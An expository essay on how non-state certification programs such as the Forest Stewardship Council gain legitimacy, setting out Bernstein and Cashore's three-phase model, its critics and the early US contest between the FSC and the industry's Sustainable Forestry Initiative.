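# How certification programs gain legitimacy without the state: the three-phase account and its fit to AI safety standards

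## Certification without government authority, and what legitimacy means here

Certification programs set rules for how firms make a product, check whether firms follow them, and give a label to those that do. Governments run some of these programs, but many have no government behind them. Environmental groups, companies and trade associations write the rules instead. A firm that ignores them breaks no law, but it may lose customers, because shops, builders and manufacturers further down the supply chain ask for the label. Political scientists call this kind of program *non-state market-driven* (NSMD). Since the early 1990s, NSMD programs have spread from timber to fish, coffee, factory labour and carbon credits, and business buyers of AI systems have begun to ask for certificates too. Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore's 2007 article *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (reprinted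 in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor*, 2011) explains how such a program might come to hold real authority over firms.

Environmental and social groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a forest certification program, in 1993. Collins Pine, an Oregon timber company, was an early supporter. The FSC sets international principles, at first nine and later ten, which guide more detailed requirements for each part of the world. A separate auditing body inspects a company's forest and either certifies the company or lists what it must improve. Scientific Certification Systems, for example, evaluated a poplar plantation of the timber company Potlatch in 2001 and published a summary. Large commercial testing firms such as SGS and Bureau Veritas also work as auditors, and the sociologist Tim Bartley notes that their businesses have tripled in size. The auditors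 need accreditation too, which the FSC itself provided when Bernstein and Cashore wrote in 2007.

In both forestry and coffee, the demand for certification labels comes from buyers, and no government official orders anyone to take part. American home builders announced a preference for certified wood in 2000, which headed off nationwide protests, according to a trade report cited in *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2003). *Maintaining moral legitimacy*, a study of sustainability labels, describes how a coffee company that wants a label has to buy from an inspected group of growers, submit its supply chain to regular audits and usually pay a fee.

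### Five features, and what each rules out

Bernstein and Cashore give the NSMD program five features. They are describing a pure type, which real programs approach more or less closely.

An NSMD program does not use a state's sovereign authority. Governments may help fund one, and their laws affect what it can do, but it does not answer to them. Cashore points out in *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* that even officials who would rather legislate sometimes promote such programs. The FSC goes further than the definition requires and bars governments from formal participation. The definition excludes labels that rest on a statute, as well as bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose authority comes from the consent of its member states.

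The program must also be an arena in which a wide range of people govern together and revise the rules as they learn. The FSC divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting weight, so that business cannot dominate. Most traditional eco-labels lack such an arena. The Nordic Swan, the example in the 2007 article, generally sets a measure of environmental quality that a firm must adopt to get the label. *Policy Convergence and Policy Diffusion by Governmental and Non-governmental Institutions* (Kern 2001) similarly treats general eco-labels such as Germany's Blue Angel as a different type from the FSC.

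A certification program gets its authority from the supply chain. Each buyer, from the sawmill's first customer to the person building a shed, chooses whether to insist on certified goods, and the program's power depends on those choices. A trade association's code differs because the association imposes it on members as a condition of belonging. The burden of certification falls very unevenly along the chain. In every sector they reviewed, Bernstein and Cashore found that firms that only had to prefer certified products in their purchasing gave support much more readily than firms that had to change their own practices. For example, a retailer can ask for certified timber at fairly low cost, but the forest owner has to leave trees unharvested to meet the standard.

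An NSMD program tries to change what markets reward. It deals with problems that firms would otherwise have little reason to address. This excludes the many private standards that firms want anyway, such as common accounting rules, which benefit each company that uses them. Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, describe this feature differently, as rules that govern environmental and social problems. The two versions usually pick out the same programs, but a safety rule that every firm would follow for its own profit would fit only the 2009 version, since it addresses a social problem without requiring the market to change. The 2007 wording is more useful here because it identifies the difficulty that legitimacy is supposed to overcome, which is that the rules cost firms money.

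Finally, somebody verifies compliance, and failure to comply has consequences. The usual method is a third-party audit, a check by a body independent of both the firm and the program. Most corporate codes of conduct don't meet this criterion. Neither do broad declarations such as the UN Global Compact, a set of principles that companies sign, and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Firms that endorse these keep considerable discretion over what they do. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program didn't meet the criterion either until 2005, when it began to require outside verification, though the industry kept control of how it was run.

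Bernstein and Cashore call the rules of certification programs binding and enforceable, even though a firm may decline to accept them. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, study a broader group of bodies in which companies and civil society groups make rules together, and they call such rules non-binding and voluntary. The disagreement is mostly about whether one looks at the decision to join, which is voluntary, or at the rules that apply afterward, which are compulsory. Mena and Palazzo accept that a firm that has committed itself must comply, and that one that does not comply loses its certificate and often suffers public exposure. How strongly the rules bind a firm depends on what it would lose by leaving, which is close to nothing if no customer cares about the label.

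### Grounds for support

Unlike a government, which can fine people who ignore its rules, an NSMD program can only withdraw a certificate, and a firm can give up the certificate if it finds it too expensive. If every firm reconsidered that choice each year, the program would have no authority over them. Bernstein and Cashore therefore center their account on *political legitimacy*, meaning a community's acceptance of shared rule as appropriate and justified. Borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, they describe subjects who are "willing to substitute the regime's decisions for their own evaluation of a situation". Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, concludes that there is no governance in any meaningful sense where actors reconsider their support at every decision.

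Suchman's review of research on legitimacy, *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), sorts the reasons people support an organisation into three kinds. *Pragmatic* legitimacy is support that serves the supporter's own interests. Collins Pine, for example, saw the FSC as a way to set its practices apart from those of heavily criticised competitors. *Moral* legitimacy is support for a program because it is the right thing to support, whether or not the supporter benefits. Some of the FSC's other early members, small private forest owners who were willing and able to put environmental values before profit, come close to this. *Cognitive* legitimacy is support so taken for granted that doing otherwise is hardly thinkable. Certification offers no clean case, but a hypothetical one would be a mill manager who renews the certificate every January along with the fire insurance and would be puzzled if a colleague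 asked her why.

Political legitimacy does not fit neatly into any one of these kinds. Bernstein and Cashore argue that it cannot rest on pragmatic support alone, because it has to survive decisions that go against a member's immediate interests. It also rarely, if ever, becomes cognitive, because people keep giving and demanding reasons for the rules. Their 2007 article does not name the moral kind, although Cashore's earlier work had used all three. Arguments over what is appropriate and justified take its place.

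An environmental group's support for a certification program can be pragmatic rather than moral, just as a company's can. A group that backs a program for as long as it advances the group's campaign is making the same sort of calculation as a company that backs it for as long as sales hold up, and Bernstein and Cashore describe both as strategic. Either would move beyond strategic support if it accepted the program as the proper place to settle the matter even after losing an argument there.

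A second confusion arises because "legitimacy" can refer to the firm or to the certification program. The three-phase account is about the program's legitimacy. *Maintaining moral legitimacy* instead links sustainability labels to the moral legitimacy of the company, which uses the label to signal that it behaves ethically. A company can want that signal very much and still regard the certifier as a nuisance.

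### Two ways of deciding

Suchman's kinds of legitimacy are grounds for support. In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, March and Olsen (1998) draw a related distinction between two ways people reach decisions. Under a *logic of consequences*, an actor picks the option whose expected results best serve its preferences. A sawmill owner deciding this way would weigh the audit fee, the timber she could no longer cut beside streams and the hours of paperwork against a better price or a customer kept. She would join the program if the benefits were greater, and would reconsider when prices changed.

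Under a *logic of appropriateness*, an actor asks what kind of actor it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what the rules require of such an actor there. The owner of a family forest might consider himself a responsible forester, see that responsible foresters certify their forests, and do the same. In a later paper, *The logic of appropriateness*, Olsen and March (2004) say that people follow rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. The idea has a cognitive side (the act is essential to how the actor conceives of itself) and an ethical side (the act is virtuous), so it roughly covers Suchman's cognitive and moral kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic support belongs with the logic of consequences.

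March and Olsen think that any particular action probably involves both logics, and they describe four ways the two might be related. In the developmental one, which matters most for certification, actors enter a relationship for what they can get from it, then acquire identities and rules through experience and pass them on to those who come after them. Calculation then tends to be self-limiting, while rule-following is self-reinforcing. Bernstein and Cashore expect something similar of certified firms as a program moves through its three phases (initiation, building widespread support, and political legitimacy), though they expect firms to keep calculating even in the last phase.

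A serious difficulty is that the two logics can produce the same behaviour. Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objects that they overlap considerably and that it is hard to say whether they are theories, perspectives or ideal types. March and Olsen report that devotees of each logic can treat the other as a special case of their own, either by describing rules as ways to save the effort of calculating or by describing calculation as the rule that businesspeople follow. Deference to an institution doesn't show which logic an actor is following either. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that an actor may serve its own interests better by treating an institution's rules as binding than by weighing each rule separately.

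So a membership list is poor evidence of legitimacy. A press release is too, because a firm that joined to keep a customer has every reason to talk about responsibility. Better evidence comes when the program tightens its requirements or the price premium disappears. If a firm stays then and argues for its position inside the program, it is doing something we would not expect from short-term calculation, though it may still be calculating over a longer term.

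### Legitimacy as a fact and as a verdict

Calling a certification program legitimate can mean that people accept its right to make rules, or that it actually has that right. Buchanan and Keohane call the first meaning sociological and the second normative. In their example, people who dispute the WTO's legitimacy usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about what the public believes. A certification program can also have one kind of legitimacy without the other. If every timber company in a country accepted a program whose requirements let them ruin the soil, the program would have sociological legitimacy but not normative legitimacy. An admirable program that every company rejected would have only normative legitimacy.

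Buchanan and Keohane want a standard for judging whether an institution is legitimate, and they have in mind institutions that states create. Mena and Palazzo offer such a standard for private rule-making bodies. Their criteria for input legitimacy, which concerns how a body makes its rules, are inclusion, fair procedure, an orientation towards consensus, and transparency. Their criteria for output legitimacy, which concerns what the rules achieve, are coverage, efficacy and enforcement. One could assess any program against these criteria without asking firms what they think of it.

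The three-phase model concerns whether audiences in fact accept a program as legitimate. Bernstein and Cashore decline to specify what legitimacy requires, and say this depends on the period and on the norms of the community that grants it. A chapter in the 2004 collection *Hard Choices, Soft Law* gives the practical reason that a non-state program has to be acceptable to its audiences, whatever theories of justice may require. In forestry, those audiences are landowners, forest companies and the buyers of their products.

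The two meanings of legitimacy are harder to separate than this suggests, because people accept rules for reasons, and anyone who studies their acceptance has to study those reasons too. Bernstein acknowledges that his definition of political legitimacy includes both meanings. Mena and Palazzo also combine them when they define input legitimacy partly by whether people *perceive* the rules as justified. But researchers can record which justifications a community finds persuasive without deciding whether they are good ones. The phases depend only on which justifications persuade people, so a program could reach the last phase without improving the forest.

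### Who wrote what

The account developed over five years, and its parts have different authors. Cashore set out the idea of NSMD governance in the journal *Governance* in 2002, using Suchman's three kinds of legitimacy as the theoretical base and forest certification as the case. In *Governing through markets*, Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2004) compared British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. In each, the FSC competed for acceptance with programs sponsored by industry or landowners. The three phases came later, in a 2007 article by Bernstein and Cashore, who also revised the earlier list of features. Levin and colleagues credit the phases to them.

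Bernstein and Cashore's 2007 model has broad support, but more for its first two phases than for its third. They drew on more than 230 interviews and 21 country-level analyses, gathered over seven years and mostly about forests, with further interviews and documents on programs in other sectors. They say they were building a framework and did not aim to test it. The first two phases generalise from what they had seen programs do. No program had fully reached the third, so they worked out its conditions from theories of how opposed groups learn from and persuade one another.

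## The three phases, from first members to accepted authority

Bernstein and Cashore devised the three phases to explain how companies and environmental groups might both come to accept the same certification program as an authority. A profit-seeking company has little reason to submit to a body that raises its costs and has no legal power over it, and an environmental group has little reason to endorse rules mild enough for companies to like. Bernstein and Cashore argue that the reasons for supporting a program change as it grows, because certification changes what is profitable and what firms and campaigners regard as proper.

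### Phase I: firms with little to change

Phase I, initiation, comes before campaigners put pressure on particular companies. Few customers, if any, ask for the label yet, so firms join in the hope of a later benefit or to get outside approval for what they already do. The first members are therefore mostly firms whose practices already meet the requirements or come close. The expense of changing keeps other firms out. If no firm joins, the program fails.

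Factors other than cost also affect who joins early. A privately owned company with little debt can wait longer for a return than a listed or heavily indebted one. A company with a famous brand, such as Nike, also has more leeway. Some managers expect certification to make the business more efficient, improve relations with workers and neighbours, or prepare it for future regulation. Other firms already market themselves as socially responsible. The first supporters of Fair Trade coffee, for instance, tended to be small cafés that advertised their concern for growers to educated customers. A firm that can't tell which choice would earn the most may rely on its managers' existing values. So ideas about what is appropriate play some part from the start, although Bernstein and Cashore think calculation dominates this phase.

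Environmental and social groups make a similar calculation, supporting the program if they expect it to reduce the problem they work on. This creates a niche market and a small community of firms and campaigners who benefit from each other's support and come to trust one another. At this stage the program does little for forests or fisheries, since most of the industry is still outside it and the member firms joined because they had little to change.

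Accounts of the model differ on where boycotts belong. Levin and colleagues, restating it in 2009, count firms that campaigners have shamed or boycotted among the early members in phase I. The 2007 article puts shaming and boycotts in phase II. In a footnote, it acknowledges that campaigners sometimes target firms while a program is still emerging, and says it makes the division "for analytical reasons". A furniture chain that joined in a program's second year, after protests outside its shops, would be a phase I member under the 2009 version and a phase II recruit under the 2007 one. The 2007 version is more useful for explaining why firms join, because it separates firms that had little to change from firms that joined under pressure. But its phases describe kinds of support more than periods of time, and a young program can show two of them at once.

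### Phase II: why growth is hard

To grow, a program has to win over the firms that turned it down, which make up most of the industry. Many object to the cost. Some also fear losing control to campaigners who, in their view, know little about how markets work.

The existing members don't all want growth either. A firm that joined because it already complied may earn a premium because the label sets it apart, and it loses that premium if its competitors get the label too. It gains from expansion only if its higher standards cost more than the premium brings in, since expansion would impose similar costs on its competitors. Firms that joined out of conviction are more likely to want every firm to join.

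The early members have shown campaign groups that back the program that firms can meet its requirements. These groups come to see the requirements as a minimum, and some want to raise them because the first members hardly had to change. Groups that never backed the program are freer to attack it, for example by pointing to an unpopular company that holds a certificate. Firms that have not joined want the requirements lowered, while campaigners want them kept or raised.

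To illustrate the dilemma, suppose there are ten firms, and that meeting the full requirements would cost them $0, $1, $2 and so on up to $9 per unit sold. The label is worth $2 a unit, through a better price or a customer kept, and a firm joins if compliance costs no more than that, so three firms join. Suppose also that each dollar a firm spends per unit sold produces one unit of environmental improvement. More firms would join if the program cut its requirements or if somebody made the label worth more.

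| Invented case | Firms that join | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Full requirements, label worth 2 dollars | 3 | 3 |
| Every cost cut to a third, label worth 2 dollars | 7 | 7 |
| Full requirements, label worth 6 dollars | 7 | 21 |
| All ten firms comply fully | 10 | 45 |

Cutting the requirements and raising the label's value bring in the same seven firms, but raising the value produces three times as much improvement, which a membership count doesn't show. Even when the label is worth 6 dollars, the three firms still outside account for 24 of the 45 possible units of improvement, because the firms with the highest costs also have the most to improve.

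The increase from 3 units to 7 assumes that buyers will pay 2 dollars for the label however weak its requirements are. If they will, campaigners who resist weaker requirements look unreasonable. But if buyers notice the change and will pay only 1 dollar, four firms join instead of seven, and the total falls to 2 units, less than the program achieved at the start.

Fischer and Lyon, in *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), cite Bernstein and Cashore's dilemma and build a formal model in which everyone pursues their own objective. Buyers pay a price *p*(*s*) that rises with the environmental standard *s*, but by less and less as the standard gets stricter. A firm whose cost per unit of improvement is *θ* joins if *p*(*s*) − *θs* is greater than *p*(0), the price of an unlabelled product, which means its *θ* must be below (*p*(*s*) − *p*(0))/*s*. This cutoff falls as *s* rises, so a stricter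 standard always means fewer members.

In their model, an environmental group running the label wants the largest total improvement, so it tightens the standard until the extra improvement from members who stay equals the loss from members who leave. An industry association wants the largest total profit and, under fairly weak assumptions about how costs are spread, chooses a laxer standard. The two can disagree without either being cynical or mistaken.

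### Rival labels and outside pressure

Companies under pressure usually begin by defending what they already do. Nike initially defended its use of low-wage factories, and Starbucks and Peet's said they already bought coffee responsibly. Bernstein and Cashore observe that when this fails, industry associations often set up their own programs, most of which require little change and give outsiders little say. Fischer and Lyon describe an example from construction, where a coalition of industry groups attacked LEED, a green building standard that restricts certain plastics and forest products, and promoted a weaker standard called Green Globes.

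A rival of this kind can do harm even if its label is honest. In the ten-firm example, the original label has full requirements and is worth 2 dollars. An industry association now offers a second label with a third of the requirements, worth 1 dollar. The firm with a cost of 2 dollars switches, because it only breaks even under the strict label and would keep about 33 cents a unit under the lax one. The previously uncertified firm with a cost of 3 dollars also joins the lax label. Four firms now hold certificates instead of three, but total improvement has dropped from 3 units to about 2.7.

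The result depends on the numbers chosen. If buyers would pay $1.50 for the lax label, five firms would hold one certificate or the other, and the total would rise to about 3.3. More generally, Fischer and Lyon find that two labels can produce less improvement than the environmental group's label alone. *How Does Eco-Label Competition Affect Environmental Benefits* (2020), a study of forests in Cameroon and Gabon, likewise says that an industry label may raise or lower the benefits, depending on what buyers will pay and how compliance costs are spread across the forests.

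Campaigners mainly use boycotts and public shaming to make joining worthwhile for companies. These tactics make it costly to stay out, which in the example has the same effect as raising the label's worth from 2 dollars to 6. Campaigners often target the businesses that buy from a company, because those businesses have less to change. In the "dirty gold" campaign, American clothing companies responded much more readily than the mining firms that supplied them.

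Demand still grows slowly, partly because many consumers don't know the labels. Even if half the market insisted on certified goods, members who left the program or cheated could still sell to the other half.

Cashore calls the way out a "chicken and egg" process, in which more certified supply encourages more demand, which encourages more supply. He advises programs to reward the best producers early and not to add new burdens for them, since the real improvements come from firms that join later. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) similarly argue in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards* for judging a strategic choice partly by whether it might later set off a "race to the top". On that view, a program could reasonably admit seven firms at a third of the requirements if it could later raise the requirements without losing the firms. The danger is that it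 never manages to raise them, since the firms it admitted on easy terms will have votes by then.

### How norms enter

If firms and campaigners acted only on strategic calculation, we would expect rival programs to diverge in their requirements and in how they are run. Bernstein and Cashore found a good deal of divergence, but they also found convergence, and in some sectors the two alternated. They explain the convergence by the logic of appropriateness, under which actors do what is proper for their kind. In Suchman's terms, moral reasons for support begin to join the pragmatic ones.

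Some of the relevant norms come from world politics. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, treats open markets as compatible with environmental protection and calls for concerned citizens to take part in environmental decisions. Certification fitted both ideas because it works through markets and gives outside groups a say. It also avoided quarrels over sovereignty because it regulates firms rather than states. The International Labour Organization rejected a proposed "global social label" for whole countries because developing countries feared it would become a trade barrier.

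These norms constrain programs as well as helping them. A program that excludes affected groups can be accused of being undemocratic. This accusation led the Marine Stewardship Council, a fisheries program, to review its governance.

Programs also converge because they imitate their competitors. The Fair Labor Association, which came out of a partnership in the American clothing industry, at first had no mandatory standards or independent checks on compliance. It introduced compulsory third-party audits in response to competition from the Workers Rights Consortium, which had emerged partly because social groups and institutional buyers felt excluded from the association. Similarly, the American forest industry eventually gave an independent board control over the rules of its Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Imitation makes the imitator more respectable, but it also strengthens the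 original program, because the imitator treats it as the standard that others have to match.

Such moves may have effects that an industry program did not intend. If it recruits a business-friendly environmental group to look credible, for example, that group will still try to influence the program from inside and will share information with more critical groups. As more people learn how the industry works, exaggerated claims on either side become harder to maintain.

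Dingwerth and Pattberg (2009), in *World Politics and Organizational Fields*, put more weight on this kind of contact. They argue that sustainability rule-makers came to form an organisational field, a set of organisations that deal with one another regularly and share core norms. A new program entering such a field would face existing expectations about what a proper program looks like.

Learning through argument is the third route, and forestry has the best example. Most leading environmental groups at first opposed certifying timber from plantations or old-growth forests. After long discussions, activists accepted that fast-growing plantations could reduce the demand for timber from elsewhere, and the FSC accepted responsible harvesting in old growth. The same discussions produced the idea of "high conservation value" forest, which both sides now use. The International Forest Industry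 Roundtable publicly adopted nearly all of the FSC's principles and criteria. When this failed to satisfy environmental groups, it sought agreement with them through a forum called the Forest Dialogue.

The plantation example is evidence of learning, but only weak evidence that anyone's sense of what is appropriate had changed. The activists learned a fact about timber supply and may have kept the same goals.

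### Where phase II can lead

Bernstein and Cashore describe three possible outcomes of phase II. Public attention and competition between programs may push governments to regulate the problem, though they think this unlikely at the global level, where the obstacles that blocked treaties remain. Programs may continue to diverge and converge without settling, which would leave isolated successes and confused buyers. Or enough of the sector may agree on a common project and on following the rules, which is phase III.

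Auld, Balboa and colleagues (2009), in *The emergence of non-state market-driven (NSMD) global environmental governance*, extended the list to five futures, which Levin and colleagues summarise:

- full political legitimacy
- a strong program confined to a niche or small market
- an established but weak program
- a hybrid of government and private authority
- government regulation of the problem

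The longer list is better because it separates two ways a program can fall short, having few members and having weak requirements. In the invented example, a strong niche program has three firms meeting the full requirements, while a weak established one has seven firms meeting a third of them. Levin and colleagues add a "symbiotic" program, which attaches to an existing government scheme and fills gaps in it.

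### Phase III: arguing inside the program

In phase III, firms, campaigners and other affected groups see themselves as members of one political community, which grants the program authority to govern. They still fight over the rules and pursue their own interests. But firms no longer weigh whether to support the program on purely strategic grounds, and they work through it to get what they want. Environmental groups stop making their support depend on a particular requirement and accept the program as the proper place to work out requirements.

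The label and the supply chain still matter because buyers use them to recognise and enforce compliance. But once virtually every legitimate firm is in the program, it can raise its requirements without exposing members to competition from cheaper, uncertified rivals. That would remove the phase II dilemma. Bernstein and Cashore don't specify the form, which might be one program for the whole sector, a network of programs with shared norms, or a common set of minimum standards.

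Of Suchman's kinds of legitimacy, moral legitimacy is closest to what the logic of appropriateness adds in this phase. A firm thinks a company like itself should accept the program's decisions. It approves of the program's right to decide, even if it dislikes many of the decisions. Purely pragmatic support is too weak for this phase, and cognitive legitimacy would leave no room for the arguing that happens during it. Levin and colleagues note that self-interested support is still necessary, because few firms would join without it.

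A firm in phase III can still pursue profit, as long as it does so in ways the community regards as proper, and the community's members often argue about what counts as good. Bernstein and Cashore are therefore not contrasting good values with the pursuit of profit.

The conditions for reaching this phase come from research on other kinds of dispute. Studies of rival coalitions in public policy suggest that opponents with different core values can learn from each other if they have a forum where experts from each side present evidence and criticise it. One such study found that trust, fair procedure and agreement that the process was legitimate had the strongest statistical associations. Work drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas adds that participants need some shared understanding of the world, must be open to persuasion, and can't use their rank to get their way, hide information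 or make threats.

Bernstein and Cashore therefore propose that a program needs forums for exchanging expert information, databases of experience and agreed best practices, and a sense of community among its members. Fairness matters most for building that community. By this they mean that weaker participants, such as small producers and groups from poorer countries, must have a reasonable chance in practice of affecting the outcome, and that everyone must feel some ownership of the decisions that affect them. A formal vote is not enough for a small forest owner who can't afford to attend the meetings.

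The three-phase account presents the learning processes as necessary conditions, without claiming that a program with good forums and fair rules will reach phase III. It also allows for other explanations.

### Objections to the model

Phase III is hard to observe. Bernstein and Cashore refer at different points to "a critical mass" of a sector, to the full range of stakeholders and to virtually all firms, and they put no number on any of these. Even high coverage would not show that a program had reached phase III. A program could certify nearly every firm in an industry because three large retailers insist on the label, and lose most of them if the retailers changed their minds. Bernstein and Cashore also leave the institutional form open, which makes the phase even harder to rule out. They defer testing to later research and call for systematic study of what motivates firms and campaigners.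 That is reasonable, but researchers would first have to decide what counts as reaching phase III.

The account is also circular, as Bernstein and Cashore acknowledge. Honest argument helps make a program legitimate, but research finds that it mostly takes hold where norms are already well established, so people need to regard the program as legitimate before they will stop manoeuvring. Bernstein and Cashore answer that early learning helps participants design fair procedures, and that genuine deliberation comes late, once people are used to the program's norms. This resolves the circularity only if firms and campaigners have selfish reasons to build fair procedures early. Sometimes they do, because a program that looks unfair has trouble attracting campaigners, and the label is worth less without them.

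Self-interest might also explain convergence without norms. If large buyers begin to refuse labels that lack independent audits, an industry program will add audits to keep its customers. Bernstein and Cashore reply that strategic action explains only part of what they observed. They think firms still pursue profit, but within a changed understanding of how a respectable business behaves, and they point to companies and associations that had begun to justify certification as an ingrained business practice. They also concede that strategic and normative motives become hard to separate in phase II.

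The reply has some force, because something must explain why buyers started to care about independent audits. But the explanation may be that they feared a boycott. And if every profitable adjustment to new expectations counts as evidence for the logic of appropriateness, it is hard to say what would count against it.

A further objection is that convergence may not happen. Luc Fransen's *Why do private governance organizations not converge* (2011) finds it "virtually absent" in the clothing industry, one of the main industries in the optimistic literature. He attributes this to lasting political differences between the interest groups that create and support the programs. The Fair Labor Association's adoption of audits is compatible with his finding, because two programs can both use auditors and still disagree about what the auditors should look for and who should be in charge. Copying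 one feature therefore seems to be weak evidence that a community is forming.

Fransen and Conzelmann (2015), in *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards*, compare four sectors. Programs are fragmented in forestry and clothing but cohesive in chemicals and electronics. They attribute the difference to the characteristics of each industry and the design of its first program. The 2007 model allows for both patterns but doesn't predict which one a sector will show. Cohesion is also different from phase III, because a sector can be fairly united around rules that outsiders have little part in making. The chemical industry, for example, kept control of its Responsible Care program.

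### Three signs of moral acceptance

Bernstein contrasts legitimacy with two other ways of getting people to obey, coercion and inducement. In certification, the threat of a boycott works like coercion and a price premium is an inducement. Evidence of moral acceptance therefore has to come from situations where neither can fully explain what a firm does. Bernstein and Cashore give no checklist for finding such evidence, but one interpretation of their description of phase III suggests three signs to look for.

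First, firms in phase III should stay with the program when a rival makes a slightly better offer, because they no longer treat support for the program as an open question. Suppose a sawmill could switch to a label with lower fees and looser rules that its customers accept just as readily. If it stays, it may think the original program has a better claim to set the rules. But if its biggest customer accepted only the original label, staying would not be evidence of that belief. A firm can also stay out of habit or because switching is expensive.

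The second sign is that firms obey rulings that hurt them. Under the model, members of a legitimate program replace their own judgement with its decisions. A fishing company fits this if it stops fishing in a profitable area because the program told it to, when it could have left the program at little cost. The loss has to be larger than the benefit of membership, because a firm that gives up 1 dollar a unit to keep a label worth 2 dollars may be obeying only because it profits.

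The third sign is that firms dispute the rules but not the program's right to make them. In phase III, firms still calculate strategically, but about what to do within the program rather than whether to have it. A company that appeals against a new limit on logging, loses, and then campaigns to change the limit at the next review accepts the program as the place to settle the matter, unlike one that says campaigners have no business telling it how to log. This sign is the easiest to fake, because complaining politely takes little effort, so it is the strongest evidence when it appears with one of the other signs.

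All three signs are better at ruling out moral acceptance than at proving it. A firm that leaves as soon as a cheaper label becomes available shows fairly clearly that its support was pragmatic, but a firm that stays may only be waiting for a better option. The signs also apply to campaign groups.

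## The United States: the Forest Stewardship Council against the industry's own program

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Cashore and colleagues trace forest certification to that failure, after which leading environmental groups turned to labels, hoping these would do more for forests than diplomacy had. Together with retailers and social groups, they founded the FSC in 1993 and ran it from Oaxaca, Mexico. Campaigners already knew how to punish companies with boycotts. Lawson and Cashore point out in *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification* that the FSC also gave campaigners a way to reward companies.

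The FSC divides its votes equally among three chambers (environmental, social and economic), and within each chamber equally between members from richer and poorer countries. Business members from richer countries therefore hold only a sixth of the total. Governments have no chamber, so a quarrel between countries like the one at Rio can't delay a standard.

The legal scholar Errol Meidinger thought the result looked a lot like a legal system. *Incorporation of "Private" Environmental Certification Systems in Formal Legal Systems* (Meidinger 2000) compares the FSC's general assembly and regional standards bodies to legislatures. The auditors act as both judges and enforcers, and they have a good deal of discretion because forests differ and the principles are broad. Meidinger's impression at the time was that certification programs of all kinds had rarely punished anyone.

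### The first American members

Two American auditing programs are older than the FSC. The Rainforest Alliance, a non-profit in New York, started SmartWood in 1990, and Scientific Certification Systems, a company in Oakland, started its forest program in 1991. The FSC accredited both in 1995. By December 1997 they had certified about 3.4 million acres (1.4 million hectares) in the United States.

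Hayward and Vertinsky (1998), in *Expectations, Choices and Realization*, interviewed managers or owners at 20 of these operations, 90% of the American total. Seven were timber companies or similar businesses, four were public agencies, five were small private owners, and four were professional foresters who managed land for several owners. The smallest forest covered 9 acres and the largest, run by Pennsylvania's Bureau of Forestry, covered 1.2 million. The four public agencies managed more than half of all the certified land, although the FSC gives governments no vote.

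Collins Pine had certified 94,000 acres around Chester, California. It hoped to stand out from its competitors, and the Collins family wanted to confirm that the company managed the land according to the family's values of stewardship. Seven Islands, which managed 975,000 acres in Maine for the Pingree family, also wanted to show the owners that its forestry was good.

Fourteen of the 20 operations also expected a higher price for certified wood. Five of the seven companies expected to protect or widen their access to markets, and three wanted to limit the damage environmental campaigns could do to their sales. Big Creek Lumber, a California company, had faced the threat of campaigns by Earth First and Greenpeace for two years. This fits the 2009 version of the model better than the 2007 version, because the 2009 version puts some targeted firms in phase I. The small owners talked more about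 stewardship and learning to manage their forests better. None of them wanted protection from protesters, because they didn't expect anyone to protest against them.

The three-phase model predicts that the first members would have little to change, and most of the managers said this was true of them. Nearly 70% of the companies and public agencies had to change something in their planning, but most of these called the changes slight. More than half of the small owners and professional foresters reported no required changes. Hayward and Vertinsky found this puzzling, because SmartWood had told most of those owners to improve their plans as a condition of the certificate. The managers seem not to have counted improvements they already intended to make.

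Newsom, Bahn and Cashore (2006), in *Does Forest Certification Matter?*, looked instead at the conditions that SmartWood attached to certificates, and concluded that even early adopters had to make important changes. Operations had fewer changes to make in states where government guidelines for careful logging were compulsory. The two studies can be reconciled, because a long list of conditions, such as a forest inventory, a fire plan and a map of rare plants, may not require the owner to give up much timber. The model depends on the cost of the changes, which a count of conditions doesn't measure.

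Audit costs per hectare varied widely with the size of the holding. The average was 37 cents, but one owner of fewer than 20 hectares paid $111, while a large company paid 20 cents. No price premium had appeared by the end of 1997. Members may have stayed because they were waiting for one rather than out of moral support, since many told Hayward and Vertinsky that they expected a premium once there were enough certified suppliers. Hayward and Vertinsky also spoke only to operations that had passed their audits, so the results leave out anyone who was dissatisfied and gave up.

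Hartsfield and Ostermeier (2003), in *Certification*, surveyed FSC-certified forest managers across North America in 2002 and found that certification met public demands for accountability better than it served the managers' own interests.

### An industry program and a retail campaign

Most large American timber companies did not join the FSC. Their trade body, the American Forest & Paper Association, gave them an alternative, the SFI, which was running by 1995. Home Depot, the country's largest lumber retailer, did not commit to certified wood until four years later, so the industry had its own program in place before American buyers put much pressure on it.

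The association required all its members to comply with SFI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, whereas companies chose whether to seek FSC certification. In its first years SFI was closer to a trade association's code than to an NSMD program, and it did not depend on outside audits. Environmentalists' favourite example of what this allowed was Pacific Lumber, which owned the Headwaters redwood forest in northern California. The company formally complied with SFI in the same period that the state suspended its licence to practise forestry after hundreds of violations. In May 1999 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, issued a press release warning of a "green scam" by the association.

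Campaigners meanwhile picketed the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Market forces foster sustainable forestry*, and both companies later worked with them. Auld (2012) dates the turning point to 26 August 1999, when Home Depot's chief executive announced a new purchasing policy on certified wood. The home builders Centex and Kaufman & Broad made commitments in March 2000, and Lowe's, the second-largest home-improvement retailer, did so that August. The lumber chain 84 Lumber also followed.

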